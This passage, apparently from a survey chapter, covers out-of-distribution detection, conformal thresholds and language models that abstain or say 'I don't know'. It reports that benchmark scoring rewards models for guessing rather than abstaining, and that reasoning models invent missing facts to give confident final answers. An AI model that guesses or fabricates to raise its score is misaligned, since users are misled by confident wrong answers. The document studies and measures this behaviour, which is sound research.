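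The experiments so far measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* that this differs from avoiding wrong answers, which is the usual reason for abstaining. Suppose a classifier for apes and bears is shown a breed of ape that was not in its training data and correctly labels it "ape". A benchmark that counts this breed as an outlier rewards a detector for rejecting the correct answer. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, the benchmark rewards the detector for accepting the error.

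Jaeger and colleagues instead compared scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve, or average selective risk. They used six collections of images, including tissue slides and photographs from wildlife cameras, and several kinds of change in the inputs. These are the results for a large network trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better:

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
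| Same distribution as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

No published method in the tests beat the simple softmax baselines across the full range of changes. The specialised out-of-distribution scores did best mainly when new classes came from a very different kind of image, and not always then, as the last row shows. On this evidence the Mahalanobis score would be a poor default, though a designer who expects many new classes might still choose it.

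The Mahalanobis score does much better on new classes here than in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, probably because this network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, and so had features for many objects outside its 100 classes.

Some earlier comparisons may also have understated how well the softmax performs. At the standard 32-bit precision, a computer rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the large network on CIFAR-10, higher precision raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.859 to 0.949.

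### Information the classifier never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues go further and argue that no better score can fix detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Their main argument is that training does not require a classifier to learn what distinguishes known classes from unknown ones. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, the embeddings of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

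To estimate how much information was missing from the embeddings, the researchers gave a linear classifier the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even this classifier made errors when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect with the largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet. The researchers treat this shortfall as irreducible for any detector that uses the same embeddings, although a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better.

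A detector may miss useful information that the embeddings contain. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so a designer would have to know what the anomalies will look like to choose the right directions.

Softmax scores have a different weakness, because they don't reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one official label. The network rightly assigns these low confidence, although they come from the training distribution. Its uncertainty separated these ambiguous photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted,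 on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did even worse, accepting over 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI, at the same kind of threshold. Accepting these examples is less worrying than accepting unrelated inputs, because SNLI poses the same task and many of the model's answers may have been correct.

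The usual remedies helped only in part:

- *Measuring epistemic uncertainty.* As training data accumulate, the posterior settles on one set of weights and the disagreement disappears, even for unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three classes, more data made detection worse.
- *Training on sample outliers.* Teaching a network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most tests. It also lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
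- *Adding a class for "anything else".* A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often missed hamsters and mice.

Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that designers should first decide whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A digit reader given typed digits for the first time would be more useful if it read them than if it flagged them all.

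### A limit on false alarms

None of these scores has a natural threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose one with a guarantee for any score. The method computes a p-value for each new input as conformal prediction does for a label, by comparing the input's anomaly score with those of calibration inputs from the ordinary distribution. By the same rank argument, the chance that an ordinary input has a p-value of t or less is at most t. A system that abstains when the p-value is 0.01 or less therefore raises a false alarm on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, on average over calibration sets.

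This guarantee requires no assumption about the anomalies, because it doesn't ensure that the system will catch any. If the score were Glow's density, the system would still abstain on about 1% of the ordinary photographs, as guaranteed, but probably on hardly any house numbers.

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who check them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A p-value threshold of 0.01 produces about 99 false alarms, so about half of all alarms are false even if the system catches every fraud. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. To keep this rate to 10%, the system sorts the 10,000 p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.1 × k/10,000. It then flags the payments with the k smallest p-values. To flag 100 payments, it needs 100 p-values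 of 0.001 or less, which are possible only with at least 999 calibration examples.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts them together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average. But Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a batch contains any anomalies, can raise too many false alarms. With a large calibration set and three test inputs per calibration example, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. They also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though these sometimes catch fewer anomalies. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to check generated designs, notes that others have extended both single and multiple tests to covariate shift.

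### A limit on missed anomalies

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to detect anomalies better than chance without assumptions about what the anomalies are like. They might, for example, come from a distribution almost identical to that of ordinary inputs.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume that unlabelled data containing some anomalies are available and that their share is known. Their example is a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Scientists have a clean collection of known species and an unlabelled sample in which a share α of the insects belongs to new species. Let F₀(t) be the proportion of known insects with an anomaly score of at most t, and let Fₘ(t) be the same proportion for the mixed sample. The proportion for the new species is then

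Fₐ(t) = (Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)) / α

Suppose the sample has 1,000 insects, of which 10% are new, and 860 of the 1,000 score 3 or less. In the clean collection, 95% score 3 or less, so about 855 of the sample's 900 known insects should too. The other 5 low scores must come from the 100 new insects. A threshold of 3 therefore catches 95% of the new insects and raises false alarms on 5% of the known ones. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a chosen limit q.

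The estimate is sensitive to chance. If 870 insects in the sample had scored 3 or less, the estimated miss rate would have been 15%. To ensure with probability 1 − δ that the true miss rate is at most q + ε, each of the two collections must contain more than

½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. With δ = ε = 0.05, this is about 7,900 if half the sample is new, 315,000 if 10% is new, and 35 million if 1% is new.

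The guarantee holds for any anomaly score, but with a useless score, catching 95% of new species would mean also flagging about 95% of the known ones. In experiments on six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The detection rate was very close to the 95% target on the three largest.

If α is unknown, an upper bound is enough, provided that new species don't tend to score lower than known ones. But a loose bound increases the false alarm rate, which rose by 1 to 34 percentage points when Liu and colleagues overstated α by one percentage point or less.

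Liu and colleagues also assume that future anomalies come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. This is reasonable for insects in a river, but a spammer can look for messages that score just below the threshold. The researchers say that their guarantee makes no sense in such a setting.

### When detection can't be learned

Often the learner has no mixed sample and has to train on familiar inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when such a learner can approach the performance of the best possible detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper.

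If the collection includes all pairs, even those that overlap, no algorithm can succeed. If overlapping pairs are excluded, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can succeed if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it offers little practical reassurance because even a small colour image can take 256^3072 different values. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but they find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

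Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out which assumptions are enough. They also consider a weaker kind of success, in which the learner eventually succeeds but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution:

| Assumption | Can a learner eventually succeed? | Is a fixed number of examples enough? |
|---|---|---|
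| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs that fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, with a density for the familiar inputs | Yes | No |

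The absence of overlap is not enough. Suppose, for example, that the training inputs are 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. They may come from the whole interval, in which case 0.5137 is probably an ordinary input. Or they may come from a fixed list of a billion numbers, with the anomalies lying between them. The 1,000 examples look the same in both cases, but the correct decisions differ.

This problem disappears if every anomaly is more than τ away from every familiar input. The system can then accept any input within τ of a training example and abstain on the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate.

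The number of examples needed can still be enormous. Suppose an input consists of ten measurements between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.5. A simple proof divides the input space into about 280 million cells, each small enough that one training example inside it makes the whole cell safe to accept. The resulting bound requires about 10 billion examples to bring the expected false alarm rate down to 1%.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap, possibly in a network's embeddings if not in the raw inputs. Whether the gap exists depends on what the network has learned. In the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the embeddings of dogs overlapped with those of cats, so no number of training photographs would have let this method separate them.

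## Language models that say they do not know

A designer can add ⊥ to a form-reader's short list of labels, but a language model has no such list because it writes text one word or word fragment at a time. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris", "It's Paris" and a paragraph about Paris are all correct. The model may spread its probability over so many wordings that each one is improbable, even if it would name the same city every time. The probability of the exact text is therefore a poor measure of confidence in the answer.

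The hypothesis class is also hard to use because it consists of every possible setting of the network's billions of weights. Nobody can list the settings that fit the training text or check whether they agree on a new question. "I don't know" is also a string of words that the model has learned to produce, so the model may produce it for a question it could have answered or fail to produce it for one it couldn't.

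In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues made an influential early attempt to measure a model's confidence, using two scores. For P(True), the model proposes an answer, and the score is the probability of "true" when a second prompt asks whether that answer is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues credit this work with showing that, given the right prompt, larger models give better-calibrated estimates of their own correctness. Scores based on the question alone are more limited because, as Davidov and colleagues note, a question often gives little information about where a long solution will go wrong.

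### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that the text omits. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often new facts will come up: take the share of facts that have appeared exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will state dates for these people too, and nearly all the dates will be wrong. With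 probability at least 99%, its error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. For s = 20%, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is 18%.

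These errors are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for any other. It makes no errors if the database is correct, but it doesn't imitate the text, so its δ is large.

In the second stage, developers train the model further to remove errors, and they judge the result by its benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. An answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine worked this way, while the other gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

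Their remedy is to state the price of an error in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.2, and one that is 70% likely to be right has −0.2. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t, except that the model can read the cost and adjust to it.

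Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, then compares the two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. The test set was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score without the check, when told an error costs 1 | Score with it |
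|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the ordinary prompt, the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected the check.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The rule removes the incentive to guess, but a model needs a good estimate of p to follow it.

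### Confidence scores outside the model

A developer can leave the model unchanged and use a separate score to decide whether to show its answer. Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced one such score, *semantic entropy*, in 2023. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning so that differences in wording don't count, and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten answers all name Paris in different words, the entropy is zero. If four answers give one date, three give a second and three give a third, it is 1.57 bits. The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, just as an ensemble can't detect a misleading feature that all its members have learned.

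Another kind of score checks the answer against evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use a language model to split a scientific claim into the conditions it depends on. A second model estimates how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", or abstains if its confidence is low. "Not enough information" is a conclusion about the evidence, so it can be wrong like the other two answers.

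In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used conformal methods to set the confidence threshold below which the model abstains. Their system samples several answers and scores confidence by having the model judge how similar they are. It then sets the threshold using calibration questions with known answers. The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of *all* questions, including those on which the system abstains. Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so it never increases this share, though it can increase the error rate among the remaining answers.

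In the basic version of this calculation, the system picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

on n calibration questions. With 999 questions and a limit α of 5%, it may give at most 49 wrong answers. If it answers 600 questions and gets 49 wrong, its selective risk is 8.2%. As with other conformal methods, new questions must be exchangeable with the calibration questions.

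### Training a model to abstain

The third approach trains the model itself to output "I don't know". TruthRL does this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Kalai and colleagues' rule gives the same scores at t = 0.5.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why training a model to abstain helps. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A confidence threshold withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, which leaves 15 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 21%. A second system, trained to abstain, also withholds 30 answers, on questions of which the original model got 25 wrong, but its training has corrected four other answers. It makes 11 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 16%. Its risk is lower because it gets more answers right, although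 it is no better at choosing when to abstain.

The researchers found this pattern with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained. When semantic entropy was used to decide which questions the original model should skip, at the same answer rates, the figure was 84.6%. Most of TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers, as did SelectiveNet's advantage over softmax thresholds for images.

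They then trained each model only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. The table compares the average selective risk of three abstention-training methods with that of thresholds set to give the same answer rates. The last column uses a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

| Abstention training | Its selective risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
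|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Across three versions of TruthRL, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its lead came from Qwen3-8B, while TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 percentage points on the other two models. The difference is modest, but a threshold also has the advantage that a developer can change it without retraining.

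The three versions of TruthRL also show that changing the reward for abstaining doesn't reliably change how often a model abstains, at least with this training method. Their rewards for abstaining were −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the best policy would be to answer when the probability of being correct exceeds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. However, their answer rates differed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

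*Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning* makes training depend on what the model can already answer. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers at NAVER Cloud and two Korean universities sampled five answers to each training question from Llama 3.2-3B. They gave each example a weight of (5k + 1)/6, where k is the share of the five answers that were correct. If none was correct, they added a marker for "I don't know" after the right answer in the training target. The resulting model always writes an answer and sometimes marks it as doubtful.

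They compared the method with R-Tuning on general questions (HaluEval), medical questions (MedQA) and science questions (SciQ). The second and last columns of figures follow by arithmetic from their published rates:

| Test and method | Accuracy, ignoring markers | Answers marked "I don't know" | Correct answers marked | Error among unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, R-Tuning | 30.3% | 78% | 50% | 33% |
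| HaluEval, knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 43% | 11% | 54% |
| MedQA, R-Tuning | 19.7% | 87% | 75% | 63% |
| MedQA, knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 45% | 22% | 73% |
| SciQ, R-Tuning | 64.6% | 55% | 44% | 21% |
| SciQ, knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 11% | 4% | 33% |

Knowledge-weighted training marks far fewer correct answers than R-Tuning does, and its markers are more informative. On MedQA, 91% of the answers it marks are wrong, compared with 81.5% of all its answers. For R-Tuning the figures are 83% and 80%, so its markers are hardly better than random ones. But knowledge-weighted training also leaves many more answers unmarked, and more of those are wrong. The two methods' answer rates differ too much for these results to be used to compare their risk at the same rate. With either method, most unmarked answers to the medical questions are wrong.

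### Questions that nobody could answer

A user may also ask a question that has no answer, or one that leaves out necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't mention. The model could learn the weight by asking the owner, but not from more training data.

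The AbstentionBench benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They counted any response that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem as an abstention. A small language model classified the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

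Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting the models reason at greater length raised accuracy further, but abstention stayed the same or got worse.

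The models often mentioned the missing information in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes because they had invented the missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training causes this. This kind of training typically rewards correct final answers to problems that all have one, so the model gains nothing by abstaining, as with ordinary benchmarks. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

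### Scores in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors more than abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero when the test began in November 2025. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 that autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. GPT-6 Astra had led the earlier version with 44.

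Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If the penalty for an error were 3 points and the answers stayed the same, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

The test also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. A model can easily achieve a low rate by hardly ever answering. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate on the earlier version was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that was not among the leaders on accuracy or net score.

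### Signals inside the network

A probe can predict a model's errors only if the model's activations contain information about them. Davidov and colleagues' probe has about 10,000 parameters and reads the activations of a model with billions. Qwen2.5 answered 43% of olympiad problems correctly when it never abstained. When the probe stopped 90% of the model's attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best simpler method.

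In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found activation patterns in the language model Gemma 2 that distinguish people and films it can recall facts about from those it can't. These patterns influence whether the model abstains. It declined questions about famous people when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" pattern, and it invented facts about obscure people when they strengthened the "known" pattern.

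Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore give a false answer when a question contains a familiar name but asks for an unfamiliar fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he had not written.

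*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states also reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models fail to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy can weaken the confidence signals in a model's outputs, but a new probe still works about as well as before. So a model failing to output "I don't know" doesn't show that it lacks the relevant information.

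### Whether this is knowledge of ignorance

A KWIK learner abstains when its data and hypothesis class don't determine the answer. For isolated facts, a language model can do something close to this. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, it is compatible with every date, so the rules that fit the text would disagree and enumeration would abstain. A language model can often reach the same decision without a list of rules by using a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which can be seen as a learned shortcut for the KWIK test.

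But the shortcut tests whether something is familiar, and the Karpathy example shows that the text may not determine the answer even when the name is familiar. The reverse error is also possible, since a model may never have seen the sum of two particular long numbers even though the rules of arithmetic determine it.

Language models also lack the KWIK guarantees. When Gemini 4 Carbon answered a question rather than abstaining, it was wrong about 7% of the time. If errors were independent, it would have only about a 48% chance of answering ten questions without an error, which is far short of the KWIK standard. There is also no limit on abstentions, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from them. If a user supplies a missing birthday, the model can use it in that conversation but may still abstain when someone else asks the next day.

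On this evidence, language models have a useful but fallible ability to predict their own errors. That makes them selective predictors of the kind studied by Chow and by Geifman and El-Yaniv, rather than KWIK learners. Kalai and colleagues' database comes closer to the KWIK standard, but only by abstaining on every question that isn't on its stored list.
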